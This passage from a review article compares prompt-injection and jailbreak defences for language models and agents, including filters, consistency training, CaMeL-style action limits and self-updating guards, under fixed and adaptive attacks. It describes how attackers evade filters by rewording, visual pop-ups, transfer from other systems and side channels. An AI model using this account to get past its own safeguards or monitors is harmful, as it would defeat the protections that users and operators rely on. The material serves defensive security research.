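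With the other defences, attacks succeeded more often than they did without a defence in 17 of the 30 comparisons. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Filters of this kind should not make attacks easier, so the more likely explanation is that different people took part in the challenges with and without defences, or that some had practised on one before trying the other. The organisers did not tell participants that defences might be present, and nothing suggests that they balanced skill or effort between the two challenges. The competition is strong evidence that people can break these defences, but it is a poor measure of how many attempts the defences stop.

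### Google's tests of Gemini

By May 2025, Google was searching for worst-case attacks in its own testing. Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks to look for an injection that would make Gemini send private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker. The injection had to work without the attacker knowing what the user had said before. The team tested each candidate on 500 conversations that the search had not used, and reported the attack success rate of the most successful candidate.

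At least one of the three attacks found an injection that worked against undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of conversations, whatever the type of information and the tool involved. Choosing the candidate injection with the best test score inflates this rate, but with fewer than 20 candidates, each tested on 500 conversations, luck would on average add no more than about four percentage points.

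Shi and colleagues then tested several defences twice, first with a fixed set of attacks that ignored the defences and then with attacks adapted to each one. They found that subtle changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well against the fixed set. They tested the model without the further safeguards that surround the public version of Gemini, so their rates do not measure how often attacks would succeed against the finished product.

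Shi and colleagues report that training Gemini 2.5 on generated attacks made it harder to attack and did not noticeably harm its other abilities. They still consider such training insufficient by itself.

Training on adaptive attacks can give only limited protection against other attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that added attacks from an automated attacker to the training data of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Across five families of fixed attacks left out of the training, the average ASR fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but for one of those families it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A new search for attacks against the retrained model still succeeded in 40.0% of cases, down from 57.5%. The share of harmless tasks the model completed also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%. He and colleagues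 found that the automated attacker had mostly repeated two patterns, so the model learned to resist those two and little else.

### Evasion or a stronger attack

He and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences, using the most successful fixed attack and the most successful of six adaptive attacks against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across the seven defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

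Part of this gap may come from the choice of test cases. The team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which it selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable in those cases. The undefended model's ASR rose from 46.2% to 57.5%. Relative to these two baselines, the average interception rate of the seven defences fell from 53% to 27%. This is still a large drop, but some of the extra successes came from easier cases or better attacks rather than from evading the defences.

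Adaptive attacks affected individual defences very differently. PIGuard's ASR rose from 5.7% under fixed attacks to 50.0% under adaptive ones, and its interception rate fell from 88% to 13%. Prompt Sandwiching's ASR was 25.5% under fixed attacks and 27.5% under adaptive ones, and its interception rate went from 45% to 52%. With 40 cases, that small rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the attackers learned to get round the defence. A buyer who went by the fixed attacks would have strongly preferred PIGuard, which did much worse than Prompt Sandwiching under adaptive attack.

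Averages over attacks can completely hide the effect of adaptation. The six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 32.1% against the undefended model, slightly below the 33.3% for fixed attacks. Attacks are called adaptive because of how they are produced, so they can still be weak. One of the six succeeded in only 17.5% of cases.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects more clearly. The researchers built 180 web pages with deceptive pop-ups and tested each defence for web-browsing agents three times on every page. They counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the action the attacker wanted, such as downloading the attacker's file. In the adaptive version, the attacker knew how the defence worked but could not see its code or internal numbers, and had at most ten tries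 per page.

| Defence for browser agents | Success rate, fixed pages | Success rate, adapted pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – |
| Detection prompt for the model LLaVA | 89.3% | 95.9% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% |

The LLaVA detector flagged none of the fixed pages. If it also missed all the adapted ones, the 95.9% success rate is roughly what adapted pages would achieve with no defence. On that assumption, SnapGuard's interception rate fell from 82% to 16%, while DeAction's went from 21% to about 23%. More effective pages would then explain all of the small rise in attack success against DeAction, but the rise against SnapGuard must come mostly from evasion.

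The difference follows from what each defence inspects. SnapGuard raised nearly all its alarms because of how visually complex the screenshot was, and an attacker can change how a page looks. DeAction checks whether the agent's next action fits the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. DeAction was still a poor choice, because it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

Most defences in this benchmark failed before attackers adapted to them. Several had stopped nearly all attacks in an older test whose pop-ups stated their harmful purpose openly. On the new fixed pages, which hide that purpose, most let through about as many attacks as having no defence. For those defences, ordinary distribution shift caused the failures, and adapting the attacks raised their success rate by a few percentage points at most.

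Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. The attacks' success rate against browser agents fell from 87.0% to 0%, but the retrained detector also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups. The 87.0% was measured with the old detector on a fixed set of pages, so the 0% appears to come from a fixed set too. The study does not report a search for new attacks against the retrained detector.

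### When searched attacks do worse

AutoDojo is a benchmark that generates new injections for each agent and defence it tests. Ma and colleagues ran it for just six rounds per target and gave it only each injection's success rate as feedback. These are their results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, with interception rates calculated from them.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Interception rate, fixed attack | Interception rate, AutoDojo |
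|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 12% | 11% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 88% | 71% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 78% | 36% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 100% | 47% |

The searched attacks succeeded more often than the fixed attack against the three filters, but less often against Spotlighting and the undefended agent. The larger drop, from 50.4% to 34.7%, was on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence. Ma and colleagues explain that the fixed attack is a blunt command, which works well when there is no defence, while AutoDojo's subtler injections are less forceful in order to avoid detection. They also barred AutoDojo from returning an existing attack unchanged, because they wanted to measure what the search itself added. The worst case is still at least as high as the average, because a real attacker could use whichever attack worked better.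 The higher of the two figures in each row is therefore the better lower limit on the worst case.

PIGuard's 28.0% is an average over tasks with widely varying rates. Ma and colleagues sorted the users' requests by how much they left to the material the agent would read. When the request specified everything, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases against PIGuard. When the request told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained, it succeeded in 54.2%. The second figure comes from only 24 cases built on four requests, but the same ordering appeared with other filters and in most of the other task sets. The fixed attack had succeeded in none of these cases, so the earlier results did not show where PIGuard was weak.

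### How realistic the attacker should be

Ma and colleagues regard the experiments by Nasr and colleagues as evidence that defences can be broken in principle, by attackers with unusual resources and inside information. Few real attackers can see a filter's confidence score or send hundreds of queries unnoticed. The two studies' results for PIGuard fit this objection. The better-equipped attack succeeded 71% of the time, while AutoDojo succeeded 28.0% of the time, or only 4.6% when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the studies also used different models, tasks and ways of applying the filter, so the attackers' resources may not explain the whole gap.

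Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether a defence works at all, and they follow the custom in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the design. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented computers is not secure. In practice, attackers may not need special access. AutoDojo's attacker had no information about which defence it faced. An attacker who uses an injection to redirect a payment also gets the necessary feedback by seeing whether the money arrives.

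Attackers can also practise on another system, as the 2026 injection competition showed. Zhang and colleagues took pages they had developed against one browser agent and tried them on two others protected by the same defences. The unchanged pages succeeded 84.1% of the time on one and 94.7% on the other. These rates are higher than untested pages would achieve, because the pages were selected for having worked on the first agent. Even so, limiting queries to one system may not prevent attackers from searching for a successful attack if they can run the same defence around another model.

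A further objection is that most attackers never adapt their attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can be useful against unskilled and opportunistic attackers. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the ASR was 0% for fixed attacks and 28.0% for adapted ones, so the overall ASR would be 2.8% if one attack in ten were adapted to the defence. A company facing many small, careless attacks could reasonably be satisfied with that rate. But the share of adapted attacks will rise if a working attack becomes public, because people copy what works within days, as the Tensor Trust players did. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the GPT-4o-mini agent completed from 66.7% to 43.9%.

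### What a failed search proves

If an adaptive attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker's search may be weak. In tests by He and colleagues, six adaptive attacks against MetaSecAlign on Qwen3-4B had attack success rates between 5.0% and 25.0%. A developer who had tried only the weakest attack could have published 5.0% as the result of an adaptive test. Ma and colleagues found that, with the same budget against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo reached a success rate of 28.0% and the best of four earlier methods reached 18.1%.

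AutoDojo's ASR against PIGuard rose slightly with more rounds, from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after twelve. When Ma and colleagues gave the program the reason each injection had failed and its filter score, the ASR fell to 23.4%, because the program optimised for passing the filter and wrote injections that the agent then ignored. A test can therefore be weak even when the attacker has a generous budget and full knowledge of the defence.

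A low attack success rate may also be due to the model rather than the defence, as it was for GPT-5 Mini under the fixed attack. AutoDojo succeeded in only 1.8% of cases against an undefended agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

### Counting the cost of a break

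If a sufficiently determined attacker can get past most defences, it may be more useful to record how much work that takes. Shi and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of security measures for models as raising the difficulty and cost of attacks that remain possible in theory.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting raised the median number of queries before a successful attack only from 13 to 14, while PIGuard raised it to 46. The choice of model mattered more than either defence, since GPT-5 Mini took a median of 58 queries with no defence. These medians exclude scenarios that the search failed to break within 800 queries, so they understate how many queries an attack needs, especially against the strongest defences. It would be better to report the share of goals achieved after 10, 100 and 800 queries, which shows both how quickly attacks succeed and how many goals the defence still blocks.

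Queries are also an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. He and colleagues report that successful attacks on Qwen3-4B needed a median of 11 rounds of search against MetaSecAlign and 19 against their own defence. A round involves a different amount of work in each of the six attacks, so the two medians cannot be converted into hours or money.

An attacker usually pays to find an injection only once. Shi and colleagues worry most about injections that work on many users at the same time. Suppose finding one costs $1,000 and each success brings in $5. The attacker breaks even after 200 successes, and doubling the search cost only raises that to 400. If the operator notices the attack and changes the defence after 50 successes, the attacker loses money in both cases. It is therefore most useful to record the cost of breaking a defence alongside an estimate of how quickly the operator would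 detect and repair a break.

The recorded number of queries needed to break a defence goes out of date, as an interception rate does. In AutoDojo, a language model writes the injections, and Ma and colleagues expect its attacks to become more effective as such models improve. A defence that took 46 queries to break in 2025 may take fewer with a newer attacking model, even if the defence has not changed.

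## Evidence that protection carries over to new attacks

Some defences have kept much of their effect against attacks that their developers had not used to build them. How encouraging this is depends on what was new about the attacks. A tester may put a new harmful request into a known attack, vary the wording or encoding of a known method, try a method that was not used to build the defence, or search for an attack that works against that particular defence. Researchers call all of these "unseen" or "novel", although a guard built to stop a method can usually still stop it when only the request changes.

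### Training a model to ignore the attack

Consistency training teaches a model to treat a request wrapped in an attack as it would treat the same request without one. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to reproduce its own answer to the clean request, including the reasoning before the answer. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) works on the model's internal activity instead:

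1. The original model reads the clean request, and the researchers record its internal activity at the last few tokens before it starts to respond.
2. The model being trained reads the attacked version of the request.
3. Training reduces the squared distance between the two recordings, added up over those tokens and all the model's layers.

The tokens, usually about six, are fixed markers of the conversation format, so they stay the same whatever the attacker writes. The model learns to carry on with the user's task if the attack is an injection, and to refuse if it is a jailbreak, because the clean request is then plainly harmful.

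Shah and colleagues trained five open reasoning models on 500 simple injections and 500 ordinary requests. They first tested the models on fixed injections from three benchmarks. They then tested each model against a small attacker model trained specifically for that target by reinforcement learning. The attacker wrote eight injections for each of 108 test examples and succeeded on an example if any of the eight worked. Against undefended models, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%.

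On the model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT against fixed attacks from one benchmark but worse against the trained attacker. With the fixed attacks, the ASR was 4.4% for BCT and 29.6% for ACT. With the trained attacker, it was 57.4% for BCT and 37.0% for ACT, which gives interception rates of roughly 43% and 63%.

ACT also did better than BCT under adaptive attack on three of the other four models, though neither defence withstood the attack on one of these, Gemma-4-E4B-it. On the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, BCT was more robust but made the model worse at ordinary tasks. The researchers also trained a similar attacker for jailbreaks, and ACT brought the ASR close to zero on three models.

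A further experiment suggests why ACT carries over better. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with text from an undefended model that had decided to comply. BCT models often then gave the harmful answer, while ACT models still refused. With ACT, the refusal seems to be determined before the reasoning starts, so an attack that steers the reasoning comes too late to change it.

The injections in the adaptive test had new wording, and the attacker developed them against the defence. But the attacker only had to make the model begin its answer with a particular word, and it started from 16 handwritten examples of known techniques. Shah and colleagues set the training budget by observing when the attacker stopped improving against undefended models. A defended model may take longer to break, so 37.0% is a lower limit. The injection tests used single messages and no tools.

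Training on generated attacks made Gemini 2.5 harder but not impossible to attack, and better-trained models are also still vulnerable. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. The most robust defender, also Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when it had the full budget. These results are good by 2025 standards, but they don't isolate the effect of training because there was no version of the model without it for comparison. The paper's results are also a reason to distrust weaker adaptive tests. Against Gemini Flash 3.6, an existing public attack program broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the paper's own program broke 6 with only 25 queries.

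### Limits on what untrusted text can cause

A developer can also accept that injections will sometimes fool the model and restrict what happens next. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on an earlier idea of Simon Willison's, which Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describes as a separation of duty between two models. The system works as follows:

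1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted material, and writes a plan of which tools to call.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material. It can return values, such as a date or a summary, but cannot call any tools.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and labels each value with its origin and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call with consequences, the program checks the labels against a set of rules and refuses a call that breaks them.

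For example, an agent asked to summarise an inbox plans to read the emails, summarise them and show the user the result. Hidden text telling it to forward the messages has no effect, because nothing in an email can add a step to the plan. If the user had asked the agent to send a report to an address given in an email, the plan would include a sending step, and an attacker could try to supply the address. The labels are meant for such cases, since a rule can use them to block sending a confidential report to an address from an untrusted source.

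CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents under prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it is designed to stop were successful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites these results and notes that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

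#### Why a guarantee is not a rate of 100%

An interception rate is an average over the attacks in a test, whereas a guarantee covers every attack that meets its conditions, including those nobody has thought of. In the notation of the previous section, a guarantee means that *s*(*a*) = 0 for every attack *a* in a defined class, so the worst case is also zero. Rewording the injection or sending it 1,000 times doesn't help the attacker, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. The absence of successful attacks on AgentDojo adds little support, because the reason to believe the guarantee is the argument from the system's structure, and a different benchmark wouldn't change that argument.

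The guarantee can still fail if one of its conditions is false:

- The user's request is trustworthy. A user who pastes in text from an attacker breaks this condition.
- The labels are right from the start. In a related system, FIDES, a value that someone forgot to label counts as trusted.
- The rules forbid the harmful action.
- Every action passes through the check, and the attacker cannot alter the program that performs it.

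The guarantee also covers only actions, so an injection can still put a false sentence into the summary. Information can leak through side channels too. If a plan opens a web page only when an email mentions a merger, whoever runs the page can learn from the visit that such an email exists. CaMeL's developers demonstrated leaks of this general type. Garby points out that most systems that track information in this way tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run, and that developers often relax the guarantee further to keep a system usable. A reviewer should check those exceptions first.

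#### Tests of systems that limit actions

Some defences outside the model have no proof that they stop every attack. Progent, for example, uses a language model to write rules about what the task requires, then checks each tool call against them. An injection can still succeed if it asks for something the rules allow. Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. But Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have tested such systems mainly on fixed attacks, which is also how they tested the filters that adaptive attackers later broke.

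They therefore ran their own test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, an interception rate of about 84%. An attack they wrote by hand to target Progent succeeded less often, at 2.6%. The result is encouraging, and the testers did not build the defence. But they used only one attack template and a weak model, and the adaptive attack may have done worse than the fixed one because it was poorly designed. The researchers say that a stronger, optimised attack has yet to be tried.

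*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast between models and ordinary code in a much longer search. An attacking program revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Across nine defence configurations and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail used ordinary code to check each response before delivery, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks were not independent trials, because each round built on the last. The check also had an easier task than most filters, because the developer knew in advance which secrets it had to protect.

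#### A proof and a rate in the same system

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) combines a guarantee about actions with a measured defence of the text. The system ranks each input by its source, with the operator's instructions highest, followed by the user's request, documents and web pages. A combination of inputs takes the lowest rank among them. A fixed program permits an action only if the inputs that control it rank high enough. Shkolnikov found no exception in 8,729 combinations of inputs and gave a mathematical argument that extends the result to chains of any length.

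The text needs a different defence because the model has to read web pages to use them. The model first rewrites each lower-ranked input as plain statements of fact, dropping any commands. It then receives the cleaned inputs with their ranks attached. Shkolnikov can only measure how well this works.

| | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Attacks on the text that failed | 94% (95% interval 88% to 97%) | 87% (95% interval 70% to 95%) |

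Even without the defence, 27% of the fixed attacks on the text failed, so the interception rate was about 92%. The fixed attacks included delivery methods that Shkolnikov had not used for tuning, such as other languages and instructions split into pieces, but not encoded text. In the adaptive test, a different model devised the attacks and had up to ten tries per scenario. The 87% applies both to attackers who knew the design and to those who saw only the output, with 30 scenarios for each.

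With so few scenarios, the drop from 94% to 87% could be chance, but the true rate under adaptive attack could also be as low as 70%. The choice of judge changes the measured rate by about as much as that drop. On the fixed attacks, searching for the injected word gave 85% instead of 94%, because the search treated refusals that mentioned the word as successful attacks.

The counts in the first row of the table are too small to support a low failure rate alone. Eight failed attacks out of eight would be compatible with a true attack success rate of 31%. The main evidence for a low rate there is the proof, and the tests only check that the program behaves as designed. Successful attacks on the text changed what the user read. In one case, the model answered a request for a summary with a poem.

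### Guards that learn from attacks

A defence that updates itself does not have to stop every new attack the first time. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed judging a defence by how well it does after seeing a few examples of an attack. For each of six attack methods, they took one successful jailbreak, had a language model write about 1,000 variants with other harmful requests, and retrained an input filter on those variants.

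The ASR fell more than 240-fold for the same variants of each method and more than 15-fold for unfamiliar variants. These are interception rates of 99.6% and 93.6% relative to the system with its original filter. The unfamiliar variants still belonged to methods that the filter had seen. For example, the researchers trained the filter on requests in a Caesar cipher or numerical codes and tested it on requests in Morse code. The experiment assumed that the operator could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, and it did not include a search for new attacks against the retrained filter.

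#### Rules written after a failure

Self-Evolving Defense, which Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, tested on three large open models, stores rules and leaves the model's weights alone:

1. Before each task, the system retrieves up to three stored rules that resemble the request, with the more general rules above them, and adds them to the model's instructions.
2. After the task, a judge reads the full record of what the agent did.
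3. If the judge finds harm, the system stores the record and writes a rule that states what to look for and how to respond.
4. The system merges similar rules and places specific ones under general ones.

The memory was empty at the start of each benchmark, so the system learned only from attacks that had succeeded against it. The table shows results for AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own collection of strategies, and X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack. Both revise their prompts in response to the defended model.

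| Model | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, with the defence | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 17.8% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 7.8% | 84% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 7.1% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 8.5% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 10.4% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63% |

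These are strong results for tests with a persistent attacker. Storing general rules also worked better than storing records of past attacks. Against AutoDAN-Turbo on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recalling the records lowered the attack success rate from 98.0% to 42.3%, turning them into rules lowered it to 28.1%, and merging the rules lowered it to 17.8%.

The defence still gave some protection after its memory stopped growing. In one run of X-Teaming against GLM-5.2, Le and colleagues froze the memory after 100 requests. Over the whole run, the ASR was 23.4% without the defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% when the memory kept growing.

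Within each run, however, the same attack program produced both the earlier failures and the later attacks, although the later attacks had new requests and wording. Le and colleagues emptied the memory between benchmarks, so their results do not show whether rules learned from one kind of attack help against another. They acknowledge that the system may do worse against attacks very different from those it has recorded.

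#### Stored internal states

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, modelled their guard on the immune system. It keeps two banks of a model's internal states, one from past attacks and one from harmless requests:

1. The guard compares a new prompt's internal state with the most similar ones in each bank, and provisionally labels it by whichever group is closer.
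2. One agent drafts a response, and a second checks whether it was right to answer or refuse. If not, the first tries again.
3. The guard holds the result in short-term memory, and moves examples that it considers new or of high quality into the permanent banks.

Leng and colleagues tested the guard on six attack methods with five models. The average detection rate ranged from 70% to 93% across models, but it varied widely between methods. With Llama3-8B, the guard detected every request encoded in Base64 and 98% of GCG attacks, but only 32% of requests translated into Zulu. With two other models, it detected 19% of the Zulu requests.

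The paper attributes much of the success to the memory, but its figures don't clearly support this. In one comparison, switching off the first step lowered the detection rate for PAIR from 76% to 57% but raised it for Base64 from 60% to 88%. The average over the six attacks barely changed (70% with the first step and 71% without).

Leng and colleagues also report about 85% accuracy on jailbreaks they describe as never seen before, and accuracy that rose over ten rounds of attack and update. This rise shows that the guard gets better at stopping repeated attacks. The prompts for the six attacks came from the unguarded models, so they do not test the guard against someone trying to evade its memory.

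#### Retraining on new attacks

EvoDefense uses its records to train a guard model and then puts them away. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoDefense*, describe the process:

1. A classifier flags a request as unsafe.
2. The guard model replaces the request with a defensive prompt, which summarises the task, names the risks and states what the answer may contain.
3. The target model answers, and a separate scoring model rates the answer for safety from 1 to 10. If the score is too low, the guard writes another prompt.
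4. During training, a library stores each request, defensive prompt, answer and score, with a note on what to improve. The researchers train the guard to prefer the prompts that scored well.

The guard did not change during the tests and had no access to the library, so any protection against new attacks came from what it had learned rather than from matching them with stored examples.

Li and colleagues trained the guard on two attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, against one model, and tested it on five methods and seven models. On Gemini 3 Flash, the guard lowered PAIR's success rate from 30.6% to 6.3% and TAP's from 29.1% to 10.3%, although it had been trained on neither. This is some of the better evidence for protection across methods and models. When they added TAP to the training, both rates fell to 3.1%. Protection against PAIR probably improved because TAP rewrites requests in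 a similar way.

All of those attacks were developed against models without the defence. Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, using AutoDAN-Turbo against the defended system, and interception rates ranged from 75% to 85% across four small models. But AutoDAN-Turbo was one of the two attack methods used to train the guard, so none of the tests used an attack that was both adaptive and absent from the guard's training.

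*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that tries to detect unfamiliar prompts and then train on them. The guard stores a statistical summary of a small classifier's internal activity on known safe and unsafe prompts. If the activity from a new prompt lies further from both groups than that of 99% of the training prompts, the guard treats the prompt as unfamiliar and retrains a small set of added weights on it.

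The team applied ten jailbreak methods to 1,050 harmful requests, and the guard flagged 992 of the results as unfamiliar. They held back 50 prompts of each type for testing and used the rest to update the guard, one at a time. The guard reached its best result after a median of two updates. After being updated on all ten types in turn, a single guard blocked 100% of the held-back prompts.

The tests measured how quickly the guard learns a method from examples, because the held-back prompts used the same method as the updates. They also excluded the 58 prompts that the guard had failed to flag. The rate for all 1,050 prompts would probably be between about 94% and 100%, depending on how many of the 58 the updated guard would block. The ten methods may not all have been unknown to the guard, since the developers had used over 17,000 other jailbreak prompts to teach it what an unfamiliar prompt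 looks like. Every update was a real jailbreak, but in public use the guard would also receive unusual but harmless prompts, and somebody would have to stop it from learning to block them.

### When a guard grades its own outcomes

A guard that learns from its failures needs a judge to detect them. If the judge misses the same kinds of attack as the guard, the guard's recorded performance can improve while those attacks continue to get through.

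Suppose that 1,000 attacks would succeed without a guard, and that the guard stops 900. Its judge detects only 20 of the 100 that succeed, so the guard's log shows an interception rate of 98% when the true rate is 90%. The guard then learns to stop those 20. If the same attacks are repeated, the other 80 still succeed undetected, so the log shows 100% when the true rate is 92%. If attackers then copy what works and the undetected kind grows from 80 to 160 in every 1,000 attacks, the true rate falls to 84% while the log still shows 100%.

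Self-Evolving Defense is exposed to this problem because the agent and the judge run on the same model. Le and colleagues took their published rates from each benchmark's official grader, so a blind spot in the judge could have limited what the system learned but would not have inflated those rates. A company using the system would usually have only the judge's verdicts.

In the immune-memory guard, an error can also reinforce itself. If the second agent wrongly accepts a harmful answer, the guard may store the attack among its harmless examples, making similar attacks look more harmless. Short-term memory reduces this risk only if the guard correctly selects what to keep. Le and colleagues found the opposite error. Their judge scored some legitimate tasks as harmful because they included suspicious-looking steps, and the resulting rules then blocked similar tasks.

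Training a guard on its own labels can work, but weekly retraining on the 2023 jailbreaks worked much less well with one week of human labels than with a month. An operator therefore needs some verdicts that don't come from the guard's own judge. Shkolnikov compared the judge's verdicts with those of a person who did not know which system had produced each answer, and had another company's model regrade 40 cases. An operator could also add known successful attacks to the log and count how many the judge finds. This would reveal the error in the example above if some of the added attacks were of the kind the judge misses.

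### What the defences that held have in common

The defences that did best under adaptive attack depend on something the attacker's text cannot change. ACT trains the model at fixed markers of the conversation format. CaMeL's plan comes from a model that never reads the attacker's text, and Shkolnikov's program relies on where an input came from. The code that stopped secrets from leaking checked the response after the model had finished, so getting the model to reveal a secret was not enough. These defences remove the easiest way to search for a successful attack, which is to reword an attack until it no longer looks like one, but they are not perfect, as the 37.0% for ACT shows.

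Protection also carries over more easily when the detector has a narrow task. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* caught nearly every attack from families left out of its training, but all of those attacks aimed to extract the system's hidden instructions. It could therefore learn to recognise that aim whatever the method. A filter against every kind of harmful request lacks this advantage, because those requests don't share a single aim.

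The guards that update themselves did best when a new attack resembled one they had already encountered. Translated and encoded attacks remained hard to detect, and in some of the immune-memory tests the detection rate for Zulu was 19%. AdaptiveGuard also needed more updates for Zulu and Base64 attacks than for template-based ones.

No test of these five guards let a guard learn from some attack methods and then face an attacker who searched with a different one. Such a test would withhold one attack family, let the guard update itself on the others, and then give an attacker time to develop attacks from the withheld family, with an independent judge scoring the results. The evidence is also thin because developers ran most of the tests on their own defences, and developers' own adaptive tests have proved too weak before, as with the thirteen image defences broken in 2020. The test of Progent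 by Narisetty and colleagues is an exception, but it is small. For the systems with guarantees, more attacks on the model would add little. Independent testers would learn more by attacking the conditions the guarantees depend on, for example by getting a user to paste in hostile text or by looking for an action that bypasses the check.
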